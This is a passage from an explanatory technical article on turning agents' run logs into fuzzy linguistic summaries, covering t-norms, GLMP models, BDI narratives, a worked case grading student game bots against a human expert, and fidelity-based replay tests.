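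Hudec and colleagues first consider multiplying the truth x by y, the size of the group relative to the largest group, but this lowers a high truth even for a district only a little smaller than the largest. They then try the formula xy / (xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)), which lowers the small district's score from 0.71 to 0.07. But for the largest district y is 1, so the score is 1 for any truth above 0. They settle on ordinal sums, a different family of functions. Printing the number of runs beside each truth would be cruder but harder to misread.

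Mirzakhanov and Gardashova (2019), in *Modification of the Wu-Mendel approach for linguistic summarization*, list further drawbacks of the method, including flaws in some of its quality measures, computing requirements that rise quickly, and heavy demands on the user or expert. Users have to define the words and may disagree on the definitions.

### Words with uncertain degrees

An ordinary fuzzy set gives each value one exact degree of membership, even though people disagree about what words mean. Ten colleagues asked how many errors count as "many" will give different answers. An interval type-2 fuzzy set represents this disagreement by giving each value a lower and an upper degree.

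Suppose the lower degrees of "many errors" for the six runs are 1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the upper degrees are 1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0. With the definition of "long" unchanged, the truth of "if a run is long, it has many errors" is 1.7 / 3.5 = 0.49 with the lower degrees and 3.2 / 3.5 = 0.91 with the upper ones. A program that requires a truth of 0.6 would print the rule for some of the colleagues and omit it for others, a difference that the single figure of 0.71 does not show.

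The range covers disagreement among the people surveyed, and the interpretation of a reader with a different background may fall outside it. The mathematics is also less settled than for ordinary fuzzy sets. *A Generic Method for the Evaluation of Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Linguistic Summaries* (2014) argues that computing truth from a plain sum of degrees, as is usual, can give inconsistent results for interval type-2 sets too, and proposes a method based on probability instead.

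### From numbers to words to broader words

Most behaviour profiles rely on layered definitions, in which a label such as "dangerous" becomes an input to further rules that lead to a judgement of the whole run. The computer scientist Gracian Trivino and his co-workers generalised this structure as the granular linguistic model of a phenomenon (GLMP). In *A Methodology for Designing Automatic Evaluators Using GLMP Paradigm*, Sanchez-Torrubia and Torres-Blanc set out the model's definitions and apply them to students' simulations of Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. Each simulation leaves a log of steps and errors, much as an agent's run does.

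The basic unit is the computational perception, a pair (A, W). A is a list of alternative words or sentences about one aspect of the situation, and W lists the validity degree of each alternative. For the errors a student made in choosing links, A might be (very low, low, medium, high, very high) and W might be (0, 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). Sanchez-Torrubia and Torres-Blanc define validity as a function of how true and how relevant a sentence is. A low value can therefore mean that the sentence is false or merely unimportant, which makes validity harder to interpret than a degree of truth.

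A perception mapping produces one perception from one or more inputs. Its four parts are the inputs, the output perception, a function that computes the output's validity degrees, and a template such as "The edge selection error is {very low | low | medium | high | very high}". In a first-order mapping, the input is a number from the log, and the function consists of the fuzzy sets that define the words. In a second-order mapping, the inputs are perceptions, and the function is usually a set of if-then rules.

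A small calculation shows both steps. Suppose that errors run from 0 to 1 and that the five words are triangles with their peaks at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Neighbouring triangles overlap so that the degrees always add up to 1, as Sanchez-Torrubia and Torres-Blanc recommend. A student has a link-selection error of 0.35 and a flow-control error (doing steps in the wrong order) of 0.10. The first-order mappings give:

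- link selection: "low" 0.6, "medium" 0.4
- flow control: "very low" 0.6, "low" 0.4

A second-order mapping then rates the student's understanding. Suppose its rules give "good" if the link-selection error is low and the flow-control error is very low, and "fair" for the three other combinations that apply here. The designer has to choose one formula for "and" within each rule and another for joining rules that lead to the same word. With the minimum for "and" and the maximum for joining, "good" gets 0.6 and "fair" gets 0.4. With the product and the sum, "good" gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and "fair" gets 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.64. The choice of formulas alone therefore changes the word the program prints from "good" to "fair". Sanchez-Torrubia and Torres-Blanc allow both choices.

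Adding up the rules also makes a label's validity depend on how many rules the designer wrote for it. "Fair" gets the highest validity in the second calculation because three weak rules support it. If a designer splits one case of danger into several overlapping rules, the sum for "dangerous" can rise even though the log hasn't changed, while the maximum can rise only if one of the new rules fits better than the old one did.

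The layers keep the number of rules manageable. A single mapping from four perceptions with five words each needs 5⁴ = 625 rules to cover every combination. If the designer first combines the perceptions in two pairs and then combines the two results, also with five words each, three mappings of 25 rules each are enough. Sanchez-Torrubia and Torres-Blanc recommend at most three inputs for any perception, with few words at the bottom of the network and many at the top. But the last mapping receives only the intermediate words. If an earlier mapping has already merged two kinds of error, the last one can't contain a rule about slow work combined with just one of them.

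Exact facts are hard to express in layers of degrees. The evaluators also give a mark out of 10, and Sanchez-Torrubia and Torres-Blanc found a full 10 hard to produce, because perfection is all-or-nothing while the method blends neighbouring words. They tried feeding the most important perceptions into the network twice, which created many rules that never applied. They also tried adding an almost sharp word, "perfect", to most perceptions. This needed fewer rules but was harder to adjust, and they consider it closer to how a teacher rewards flawless work. Someone inspecting an agent has a similar need, because "no forbidden actions" and "very few forbidden actions" may lead to quite different decisions. Giving such facts their own sharp word at every level is safer.

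*GLMP for automatic assessment of DFS algorithm learning* (2011) also applies the method, to students' runs of depth-first search, which explores a network by following each path to its end before backing up. *Linguistic reporting of driver behavior* (2011) and *Automatic linguistic reporting in driving simulation environments* apply it to recordings from a vehicle simulator to evaluate new devices for cars by their effect on driving. In the driving program, the granular model first generates a set of valid sentences about the quality of the driving, and a relevancy analysis then chooses which to include in the report.

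Both driving papers tested the program on real simulator recordings, which is a fair test of whether the layers work on noisy data. Only a comparison with driving instructors could settle whether the report's definition of "good driving" matches theirs. The relevancy stage needs a separate check, because a report can contain only valid sentences and still omit a near-collision that the analysis ranked too low.

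The granular model can also contain the quantified sentences of Yager and Zadeh, because a second-order mapping may use a quantifier instead of rules. "Few situations were dangerous" is then another perception that later rules can use. Bugarín, Marín and colleagues (2015), however, treat the granular model and quantified sentences as separate languages for representing knowledge about time series. *Hierarchical Qualitative Descriptions of Perceptions for Robotic Environments* (Muñoz, Nakama and Ruspini, 2013) presents a related layered scheme for robots, in which sentences in a formal logic receive truth values from 0 to 1.

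### Ways of combining conditions

Most of these systems need a formula for "and", and mathematicians have agreed on what such a formula must do. A t-norm is a function T of two degrees that meets four requirements:

- the order of the conditions makes no difference, so T(a, b) = T(b, a);
- the grouping makes no difference, so T(T(a, b), c) = T(a, T(b, c));
- raising a degree never lowers the result;
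- a fully true condition changes nothing, so T(a, 1) = a.

A combination is therefore never truer than its weakest condition. Since b is at most 1, T(a, b) is at most T(a, 1), which is a, and by the same argument it is at most b. So if one condition is completely false, the result is 0. The minimum and the product are both t-norms.

The mean is not a t-norm, because a t-norm leaves a degree unchanged when it is combined with 1, whereas the mean of 0.4 and 1 is 0.7. For three conditions that hold to degrees 0, 1 and 1, every t-norm gives 0, but the mean gives 0.67. A program with a threshold of 0.6 would then apply the rule "if protection is low, an opponent is close and energy is low, the situation is dangerous" to an agent whose protection is not low at all. The error grows with the number of conditions, since the mean is (n − 1) / n when one of n conditions is false and the others are fully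 true, which is 0.9 for ten conditions.

| Degrees of three conditions | Minimum | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.4, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The mean also breaks the requirement about grouping, which matters a great deal in a layered model. With the degrees 0, 1 and 1 again, averaging all three at once gives 0.67. Averaging the first two, and then averaging the result with the third, gives 0.75, while starting with the last two gives 0.5. The result therefore depends on where the designer has drawn the layers, and a reader of the final report has no way of noticing this.

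With the mean, adding a condition can also make a rule's if-part truer. *Fuzzy Implicative Rules* points out that this can never happen with a t-norm. The t-norm matches ordinary reasoning here, since "close and armed" is at most as true as "close". With the mean, an opponent who is close to degree 0.4 and armed to degree 1 is "close and armed" to degree 0.7. If the program prints the label of the best-fitting rule, it will choose the longer rule over the shorter one because the opponent is armed, which has nothing to do with distance.

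There are still good reasons to average. *Linguistic Summaries in Evaluating Elementary Conditions, Summarizing Data and Managing Nested Queries* (Sojka, Hudec and Švaňa, 2020) describes database searches in which users want records that meet most of their wishes. One record in the paper's example meets seven conditions to degrees between 0.8 and 0.9. The mean is 0.85 and the minimum 0.8, but the product is only 0.32 because each slight shortfall reduces it further. The minimum ignores everything except the worst condition, so in the table above it doesn't distinguish one partly met condition from three. For summary sentences, Hudec and colleagues still prefer the minimum to t-norms that shrink the result as the product does.

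Sojka and colleagues suggest dividing the conditions into mandatory and optional. In their example of a holiday accommodation search, a low price and a high safety rating are mandatory, while clean air and a nearby shop are optional. The program averages the degrees to which the optional conditions are met, applies the quantifier "most" to that average, and takes the minimum of the result and the degrees for the mandatory conditions. A danger rule could treat "an opponent is close" as mandatory and low protection, low energy and little time as optional. The rule would then never apply to an agent with no opponent nearby, but one missing optional condition wouldn't stop it from applying.

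A plain mean is reasonable for an overall score, such as one for a whole run, where strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. The wording should match the calculation. "On balance, the situation was fairly dangerous" fits a mean, while "dangerous because protection was low and an opponent was close" implies that both conditions held.

### Terms from the agent's own program

Some agents' programs already contain the higher-level terms needed to describe their behaviour. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program, the developer writes down what the agent initially believes, which goals it can adopt and which plans serve each goal under which conditions. In *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025) turn the logs of such agents into "narratives", numbered lists of short sentences about events.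 They plan three levels of narrative: an implementation level for programmers, a design level for software architects and a domain level for end users.

The main example is a household robot that fetches beer for its owner, up to a daily limit of ten. When the robot refuses a request, the implementation narrative lists twelve events, including the start of each reasoning cycle and the text of the message to the owner. In the design narrative, the robot adopted the goal "owner has beer", found no applicable plan, handled the failure with a plan named "too_much_beer" and told the owner. The domain narrative has three events: the robot received the request, established that the daily limit did not allow it, and refused.

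Each level has a set of events and a function ρ that lists, for any event, the events on the same level that explain it. The two upper levels also have a function b that links each event to the lower-level events from which the program derived it. The program adds an upper-level event when it finds a given series of lower-level events in the right order, even if unrelated events came in between. Because these patterns preserve order, they could express a statement such as "the agent stopped running the tests after its first failed edit", which a quantified sentence could not.

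Yan and colleagues also require the levels to agree. If one design event explains another, the low-level events behind the first must explain those behind the second. As written, the condition fails if two low-level events are connected only through a third, unless the designer also includes indirect explanations in ρ. Yan and colleagues deliberately give no general definition of "causal link", so the quality of an explanation depends on how the designer of each level specifies ρ.

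An account of this kind is more likely to give the agent's reasons than a fuzzy label attached from outside, such as "dangerous", which may play no part in the agent's choice of action. The robot, for example, evaluated the condition "too much beer" before it refused.

Even so, the program's own terms can mislead. The printed implementation narrative of the refusal ends with the goal "owner has beer" being removed because it "is achieved", although the owner got no beer. The entry apparently means only that the robot had finished dealing with the request. A programmer who knows the language may understand this, but other readers will take the word literally.

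The example also contains a small fault that would be hidden at the upper levels. In the printed code, "too much" means the owner has already had more than ten beers that day. This condition is still false after the tenth beer, so the robot delivers an eleventh. It then starts refusing, with a message that the health department allows no more than ten. In a domain narrative, the eleventh delivery would appear as the robot validating the daily limit and delivering the beer, which looks correct. To find the fault, a reader has to count the deliveries or check the definition of "too much".

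The prototype of Yan and colleagues produces only the two lower levels. The domain level requires knowledge of the users' requirements that the log does not contain, so somebody has to supply it, as a designer supplies the words in Trivino's model. An earlier version, described in *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2023), has the middle level in the first person, with sentences such as "I gave up desire …", to make it more vivid and help users identify with the agent. The sample narratives from 2025 use impersonal sentences about goals and intentions. These suit an inspector better, since someone looking for faults has little reason to identify with the agent.

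The approach requires a program with explicit goals and plans. The log of an agent that runs on a trained neural network contains observations and actions but no entries for "goal adopted" or "plan selected", so any description that uses such terms has to define them from outside the log.

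## A worked case: game-playing bots described from their run logs

Rubio-Manzano and Lermanda Senoceaín described bots, which are programs that control characters in a computer game. The bots' logs record positions and energy levels but have no entries for "brave" or "dangerous", so the researchers had to define such terms themselves. Students in an artificial intelligence course at the University of the Bío-Bío in Chile wrote the bots, and a web platform turned each log into a behaviour profile of six sentences and a grade. The program extends one that Rubio-Manzano and Trivino had written to describe human players. In the 2019 journal version, Rubio-Manzano, Lermanda Senoceaín and colleagues say that it is, to the best of their knowledge, the first use of this kind of linguistic modelling to make run logs understandable. They also surveyed the students about it. The 2017 paper includes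 definitions, rule tables and a calculated example, so readers can check most of the steps from raw positions to finished sentences.

### The game and its metrics

The course has used game projects since 2011. In the 2017 project, a bot had to survive as long as possible on a board of cells. It lost one point of energy every five seconds, and three opponents, which the students also programmed, tried to steal more. Four rewards on the board gave energy back. The teacher used to judge the bots by watching them play, which took a lot of time when one teacher had many students. The teacher also missed details, because the algorithms run very fast and debugging tools produce more data than a person can follow.

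The platform works from a log with seven metrics. Each set of four numbers below gives the corners of a trapezoid. For each of the last five metrics, the paper gives at most one term, the one used in its example.

| Metric | What the program records | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | straight line between two things on the board | close (0, 0, 4, 7); normal (6, 9, 11, 14); far (13, 16, 38, 38) |
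| Protection | obstacles between the bot and an opponent | low (0, 0, 0, 2); normal (1, 3, 3, 5); high (4, 6, 380, 380) |
| Energy | the bot's energy at that moment | high (10, 13, 100, 100) |
| Time | milliseconds since the start | small (0, 0, 90,000, 150,000) |
| Reward | whether the bot has just captured a reward | none |
| Iterations | steps the bot's algorithm took to choose the move | normal (18, 30, 42, 54) |
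| Memory | bytes the algorithm needed for the move | low (0, 0, 768, 1,280) |

No later step uses the reward metric. A profile therefore cannot state how many rewards a bot captured, although the rewards kept it alive.

Protection is a rough measure. The program counts the obstacles in the rectangle that has the bot and the opponent at opposite corners, whether or not they block the way between the two. This rectangle is usually larger when the opponent is farther away, so protection tends to rise with distance even if obstacles are spread evenly across the board. The words for protection also change abruptly, without the gradual transition that fuzzy sets should provide, because obstacles come in whole numbers and no two of the three words overlap at a whole number. For example, one obstacle is "low" to degree 0.5 and "normal" to degree 0, while two obstacles are "low" to degree 0 and "normal"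 to degree 0.5.

*Teach me to play, gamer!* (Rubio-Manzano, Lermanda and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar program to train bots that imitate human players. It replaces the count with the proportion of the rectangle that obstacles fill, which removes most of the dependence on distance.

### From metrics to judgements

The program makes six judgements about each moment of play. It judges situation, attitude, movement and resources from the metrics, and ability and skill from both the metrics and other judgements.

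| Judgement | Inputs | Labels | Combinations with a printed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | protection, distance to opponent, energy | safe, easy, risky, dangerous | 7 of 27 |
| Attitude | bot's and opponent's distances to the reward nearest the bot | wise, brave, cautious, passive | 4 of 9 |
| Movement | distance to that reward, distance to opponent, energy | good, bad, scare, kamikaze | 7 of 27 |
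| Ability | attitude, movement, time | expert, intermediate, basic, dummy | 4 of 48 |
| Skill | attitude, movement, situation | very skilled, skilled, improvable, very improvable | 4 of 64 |
| Resources | iterations, memory | from very efficient to very inefficient | none |

The printed rules for situation are:

- **Risky:** normal protection, close opponent, normal energy.
- **Safe:** normal protection, normal distance, normal energy.
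- **Easy:** low protection, normal distance, normal energy.
- **Dangerous:** low protection, close opponent, normal energy; or low energy together with low protection and normal distance, normal protection and a close opponent, or normal protection and normal distance.

The rules do not cover the most obvious danger, a close opponent when both protection and energy are low. They also do not cover any combination that includes high energy, high protection or a distant opponent, so a bot that is doing well spends much of its time in situations missing from the printed table.

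The rules also contain opinions about good play. When a reward and an opponent are both close, going for the reward counts as "kamikaze" at normal energy but "good" at low energy, presumably because a bot that is short of energy has to take the risk. A student who disagrees can point to the exact rule, which would be much harder if the teacher had given only an overall impression.

The rules for ability conflict with the aim of the game. An "expert" must have a wise attitude, make good movements and have a small time value, while a "dummy" has a large one. If time runs from the start of the session, as the 2017 paper defines it, a bot that has survived for 150 seconds can no longer fully satisfy the rule for "expert". The rule makes sense if time is the time taken to reach a reward, as *Método para medir la credibilidad de los agentes en videojuegos* (Rubio-Manzano, Lermanda and colleagues,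 2018) lists it.

### Recomputing one moment

The paper's example uses one log row from about sixteen seconds into a session. The bot is at (1, 13) with energy 17, and the opponents are at (3, 16), (4, 12) and (2, 12). Their distances from the bot are √13 = 3.61, √10 = 3.16 and √2 = 1.41, so all three opponents are fully "close". The example omits the nearest reward's position but gives its distance from the bot and from each opponent. Only the cell (9, 0) fits all four distances, so these figures are consistent with one another.

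The bot is 15.26 from the reward, which is "far" to degree (15.26 − 13) / (16 − 13) = 0.75. The second opponent is 13 from it, which is "normal" to degree (14 − 13) / (14 − 11) = 0.33. One obstacle lies between the bot and the third opponent, so protection is "low" to degree 0.5. Memory use of 924 bytes is "low" to degree (1,280 − 924) / (1,280 − 768) = 0.695, which the paper truncates to 0.69. All fourteen membership degrees in the example are correct, apart from truncated decimals like this one.

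With three opponents, the program uses different ones for the situation judgement and the attitude. The "low" protection in the situation judgement belongs to the third opponent, which is nearest the bot. The printed attitude of 0.54 is calculated only from the second opponent, which is nearest the reward. Each choice is sensible, but a reader of the finished profile would not guess that "the opponent" can mean two different bots at the same moment.

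To combine conditions, the program takes their mean, with the drawbacks described in the previous section. The six judgements then come out as follows:

| Judgement | Inputs | Printed result | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | low 0.5, close 1, high energy 1 | dangerous, 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Attitude | far 0.75, normal 0.33 | cautious, 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Movement | far 0.75, close 1, high energy 1 | bad, 0.91 | 0.92 |
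| Ability | cautious 0.54, bad 0.91, small time 1 | dummy, 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Skill | cautious 0.54, bad 0.91, dangerous 0.83 | improvable, 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Resources | low memory 0.69, normal iterations 1 | efficient, 0.76 | 0.85 |

The printed result for resources, 0.76, is wrong, because the mean of 0.69 and 1 is about 0.85. The result for skill is also 0.76, so somebody may have copied it by mistake.

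The calculations for ability and skill contain a different mistake. Both use attitude and movement, but the paper's example swaps the third input, listing situation for ability and time for skill. Those inputs would give 0.76 for ability and 0.82 for skill, the reverse of the printed values. The paper's definitions, shown in the table above, use time for ability and situation for skill, which gives the printed values. The program therefore probably calculated correctly, and the mistake is in how the paper lays out the calculation.

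The labels are a bigger problem than the numbers because none of the first five follows from a printed rule. The situation has low protection, a close opponent and high energy, but no rule for situation includes high energy. The nearest rule, for normal energy, would give "dangerous" a degree of (0.5 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. The paper gives 0.83, so the program must have counted high energy as a met condition.

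Applied strictly with the mean, the printed table would even give the opposite result for ability: "expert" 0.33, "basic" 0.30 and "dummy" 0. The inputs are cautious, bad and small, which meet none of the conditions for "dummy" (passive, scare and much time) and one condition for "expert" (small time).

The most likely explanation is that the program had more rules than the paper prints. The session totals support this, because they include a value of 31 for "very improvable", a label that no printed rule produces. The fuller tables from 2021 fit the 2017 example better. In them, low protection and a close opponent make a situation "dangerous" regardless of energy, and a distant reward with a close opponent makes a movement "bad". Both labels match the example, but the attitude would be "passive" instead of "cautious". An outsider can therefore confirm nearly all of the 2017 arithmetic, but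 not that the labels follow from the rules.

The 2021 tables also use default labels, such as "safe in any other case", for cases that no specific rule covers. Every moment therefore gets a label, but it may be a poor one. For example, a movement is labelled "good" when the bot is at a medium distance from both the reward and the opponent. If the opponent moves further away, no specific rule applies, and the movement gets the default label "scared". A separate label for "no rule applies" would have shown the designers where a rule was missing.

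### From totals to sentences

A session contains many such moments; in the 2018 version, the program usually makes its judgements once a second. For each judgement, it then adds up each label's degrees over the session. The 2017 and 2018 papers both describe the result as an average, but the printed values run up to 651.39 and can only be sums. The program divides each sum by the total for that judgement to get the label's share. For situation, the sums are 24.44 for "risky", 651.39 for "dangerous", 32.26 for "safe" and 0 for "easy". The total is 708.09, so "dangerous" has a share of 92%.

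The situation total is about four times as large as any other total for the same session, which range from 144 to 179. Each judgement adds at most 1, so the program probably judged situations more often than attitudes or movements, perhaps once for each opponent. If so, each situation in "many situations were dangerous" is a pair of bot and opponent, and a single moment with three opponents nearby would count as three dangerous situations.

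The program turns shares into words with fixed limits: "few" up to a third, "several" from one third to two thirds, and "many" above that. These limits are sharp, so a share of 66% is "several" and one of 67% is "many". The program then chooses among four sentences for each judgement. The ones for situation are:

- If one label has more than 66%: "Definitely, many situations were dangerous."
- If one label has more than 33%: "Several situations were dangerous."
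- If two labels have more than 33% each: "Several situations were dangerous, although several situations also were safe."
- If no label reaches 33%: "Diverse situations were detected during the most part of the play session."

Two labels above 33% also satisfy the condition for one, so the program must test for two labels first. Otherwise, the third sentence would never appear.

Together, these limits make the word "few" practically unusable, because the program includes a label only if its share exceeds 33%, and "few" ends at 33.3%. A bot that was safe for 70% of a session and in danger for 30% gets "Definitely, many situations were safe" and no mention of danger. This may not matter much in a game, but anyone who adapted the templates to an agent with access to files or money would have to change this step first, because the program would omit any kind of misconduct that made up less than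 a third of the run.

### A report that contradicts its own totals

Right after the totals, the paper prints a report whose heading presents it as the result of a bot's play session. The table compares this report with what the totals and templates should produce.

| Judgement | Largest share in the totals | Wording that follows | Wording in the printed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | brave, 71% | many brave | several brave |
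| Situation | dangerous, 92% | many dangerous | many safe |
| Movement | kamikaze, 57% | several kamikaze | several good |
| Ability | dummy, 57% | several times dummy | several times expert |
| Skill | improvable, 76% | many times improvable | several times skillful |
| Resources | efficient, 68% | many times efficient | many times very efficient |

(The paper's totals for ability carry the labels that belong to skill, and the other way round. The table puts them back in line with the definitions.)

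No row agrees completely, and the situation row is very far off. "Safe" had a share of under 5%, but according to the report many situations were "definitely" safe.

A later figure in the paper explains the contradiction. It shows the profiles of an expert human player and an anonymous student's bot side by side. The report that follows the bot's totals is nearly word for word the human's profile, with "bot" in place of "human player". The bot's own profile in the figure matches the totals, with many brave attitudes, many dangerous situations and several kamikaze movements.

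The sentence about attitudes independently indicates that the misplaced report almost certainly belongs to the human expert. Elsewhere, the paper puts the human player's "brave" attitudes at 57%, which produces the report's wording, "several brave attitudes". The bot's 71% would have produced "many". It is unclear how the report ended up under the bot's numbers, but nothing suggests that the program itself labels dangerous situations as safe.

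Someone who read only the sentences would have had no reason to suspect a mix-up. They are fluent and consistent with each other, since a skilful player who makes good moves will often be safe. The right and wrong reports also share the same style, because the same templates produce both. Dividing 651.39 by 708.09 reveals the error, but the reader needs the totals and a reason to divide them. If the program printed the share inside the sentence, as in "many situations (92%) were dangerous", anyone comparing the report with the totals would immediately notice if the numbers were wrong.

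The contradiction is visible only because the method leaves intermediate results that an outsider can inspect. An outsider can also use them to identify which opponent each judgement used and to show that the rule tables are incomplete. For a teacher or evaluator, being able to make these checks is the strongest argument for the approach. But it helps only if somebody makes them, and the platform was meant to save the teacher from going through the logs.

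### Comparing a bot with a human player

The students' bots had to behave like an expert human rather than play as strongly as possible, because a good opponent should be interesting to play against. To measure how well a bot did this, Rubio-Manzano and Lermanda Senoceaín had an expert play the game, generated the expert's profile and compared the bot's profile with it.

Write pᵢ for the human's share of label i, qᵢ for the bot's share and n for the number of labels. The similarity for one judgement is the mean of 1 minus the difference in shares:

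- S = Σ (1 − |pᵢ − qᵢ|) / n

The grade is the sum of the six similarities plus the 1 point that every student at the university receives. It therefore cannot exceed 7, the top of the scale.

The paper works through the comparison for attitude:

| Label | Human | Bot | 1 minus the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | 0.240 | 0.122 | 0.882 |
| Brave | 0.569 | 0.709 | 0.860 |
| Cautious | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.925 |
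| Passive | 0.017 | 0.075 | 0.942 |

The mean of the last column is 0.902, but the paper gives 0.838. For "brave", it compares the human's 0.569 with 0.172, the human's share for "cautious", instead of with the bot's 0.709. That would make the similarity for "brave" 0.603 and the mean exactly 0.838. But the paper prints 0.882 for that similarity and a sum of 3.402, which matches neither mean.

The 2018 version repeats the wrong share, the wrong sum and the 0.838, but it corrects another mistake in the definition of the function that compares two shares. The 2017 definition requires the function to equal 1 only when the first share is 1, and the corrected one requires this when the two shares are equal. The authors evidently revised this part of the text without recalculating the example.

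A larger problem is that the similarity can't fall below 1 − 2/n, which is 0.5 with four labels. The shares in each profile add up to 1, so the differences between two profiles add up to at most 2, which happens when the profiles have no label in common. Suppose the human is safe in every situation and the bot is in danger in every situation. The similarity is 0 for "safe" and "dangerous" but 1 for "risky" and "easy", which neither profile contains, so the mean is 0.5.

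With six judgements of four labels each, the lowest possible grade is 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4. This is the usual pass mark in Chile, so a bot graded only on this score could not fail. Adding more labels would raise the lowest grade further, since the minimum similarity for eight labels is 0.75.

In the published comparison, the bot was in danger for 92% of its situation total and safe for 5%, while the human was safe for more than 66%. The similarity for situation must lie between 0.50 and 0.69, whatever the human's other shares were. The clearest contrast between the two players therefore lowered the bot's final grade, which was 5.15, by at most half a grade point.

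Dividing the sum of the differences by 2 instead of n, then subtracting the result from 1, removes the minimum. The score is then the share that the two profiles have in common, from 0 for wholly different profiles to 1 for identical ones. The attitude score falls from 0.90 to 0.81. The new score is twice the old one minus 1, so the six similarities that produced 5.15 would now produce 3.30, and this bot would fail. Students would stay in the same order if all six judgements have four labels.

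Even the corrected score compares only shares, so it doesn't reflect the order of events or the length of the session. The human's attitude total was 508 and the bot's was 144, which suggests that the human survived much longer. Dividing by the totals removes this difference from the comparison, although survival was the aim of the game. A bot also loses as many points for playing more safely than the expert as for playing more dangerously by the same amount. That is reasonable if the aim is imitation, but then the score should not be used to measure how well the bot plays.

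The comparison of resources is hard to interpret because iterations and memory describe the search algorithm that chooses a bot's moves, and a human player has no such algorithm. The expert's profile still includes a sentence about very efficient use of resources, and one sixth of the similarity score depends on how closely the bot matches that sentence.

### A Turing test without judges

Rubio-Manzano and Lermanda Senoceaín call the comparison a new Turing test for game bots. They adapted the idea from Hingston's *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (2009), which proposed that a bot passes if someone playing against it cannot tell from its behaviour whether it is a human or a bot. Hingston ran the test as a programming competition, the 2K BotPrize, and found it challenging for the bots of 2008.

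In their 2018 version, Rubio-Manzano and colleagues argue that judging by eye is subjective and that observers miss much of a fast game. A computed profile treats every session the same way, and a student can learn from it that the bot is too reckless, which a judge's verdict of "bot" does not show. People still make subjective decisions when they set the corner points of "close", write the rules for "brave" and choose a single expert as the standard. The adapted test returns a grade for similarity, with no pass mark of its own and no requirement that the bot fool anyone.

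Results from the BotPrize show why a single expert is a weak standard. UT Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* reports that the two winning bots of 2012 each received a humanness rating of 52%, while the human players averaged 40%. The judges' idea of human play evidently differed from how many humans play, which supports the case for measuring behaviour instead of relying on impressions. The contest revealed this discrepancy only because it rated human players by the same procedure as the bots.

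The profile test needs the same control, because two human experts may play quite differently. One may collect rewards close to opponents while the other keeps away from them. A bot whose profile scores 5.15 against the first expert's would be about as human-like as this method can show if a second expert's profile scored 5.2, but far from human if the second expert's scored 6.8.

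## Replay tests: do the written rules reproduce the agent's actions?

The similarity score for the game bots compares the share of a session each label took up. Two players could match on every share without making the same move in the same situation. A replay test is stricter because it treats the description as a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in any situation. In the first stage, a program applies the written rules to every situation in the run log and counts how often they give the action the agent took. In the second stage, the tester runs the rules in place of the agent in its original environment and measures performance on the task.

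Most of this research concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An episode is one attempt at the task, and the return is the total reward from that attempt.

### Measuring agreement

The basic measure is fidelity. *ReShap* (2026), which presents a way of turning game-playing agents into readable models, defines it as the percentage of states in which the readable model and the original agent choose the same action:

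- fidelity = (states in which both choose the same action) / (all states tested)

A fidelity score means little without a baseline. If an agent uses two actions equally often, guessing between them gives a fidelity of 50%. But if an agent edits files in 990 of 1,000 steps and deletes a file in the other 10, the rule "The agent always edits" has a fidelity of 99% even though it misses every deletion.

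Testers therefore also compute figures for each action. Recall is the share of the agent's deletions that the rules predict, which is 0 here. Precision is the share of predicted deletions that the agent really made. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Averaging these figures over the actions gives a rare action the same weight as a common one.

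Coverage is the share of logged situations to which at least one rule applies. It needs to be reported separately from accuracy, because rules can be right whenever they apply and still leave much of the log undescribed.

### Autonomous Policy Explanation

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presented a system that lets robots describe their policies and answer questions from human co-workers. The system worked for both hand-written control logic and policies learned through reinforcement learning, and was intended partly to help non-experts diagnose faults.

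The method uses predicates, which are yes/no statements about a state. For example, a robot that balances a pole might have the predicates "the pole leans right" and "the pole is swinging right". Suppose that in the log, the robot pushes right only when the pole leans right, whether or not it is also swinging right. The program writes this as the logical formula "(leans right and swings right) or (leans right and does not swing right)", then shortens it to "leans right" with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for simplifying logic. The robot can now answer "When do you push right?" with "When the pole leans right".

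In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report that the computation the procedure needs grows as 3ⁿ/n for n predicates. That is about 5,900 for ten predicates and 174 million for twenty.

A more basic problem is that the formula doesn't reflect frequency, so a single unusual push has the same effect as a thousand. If the robot has pushed right at least once in each of the four combinations, the formula covers all of them and shortens to "always", and the user learns nothing from it. When Terra and colleagues ran the method on four tasks, it produced no description for two of them.

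### From logged steps to weighted rules

Terra and colleagues replaced the exact formula with a summary of the frequent cases. A language model translates the user's question into a database query, and the program then works with numbers and templates. The researchers also tried having three language models write the summary, but the models left out some of the information and made mistakes in the rest.

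The program first finds the limits between words such as "low" and "high". For each feature of the state, it trains a small decision tree (a chain of yes/no questions about numbers) to predict the agent's action from that feature alone. The values at which the tree splits become the limits. "Low" therefore means "below the value at which the agent tends to act differently", which helps fidelity but may not match ordinary or expert usage. In the researchers' example, an expert calls a signal-to-noise value high when it is above 13 decibels, while the limit found from the data may be 10. Using the median as the limit is simpler, but it gave lower accuracy on all four tasks, by 1.6 to 15.2 percentage points.

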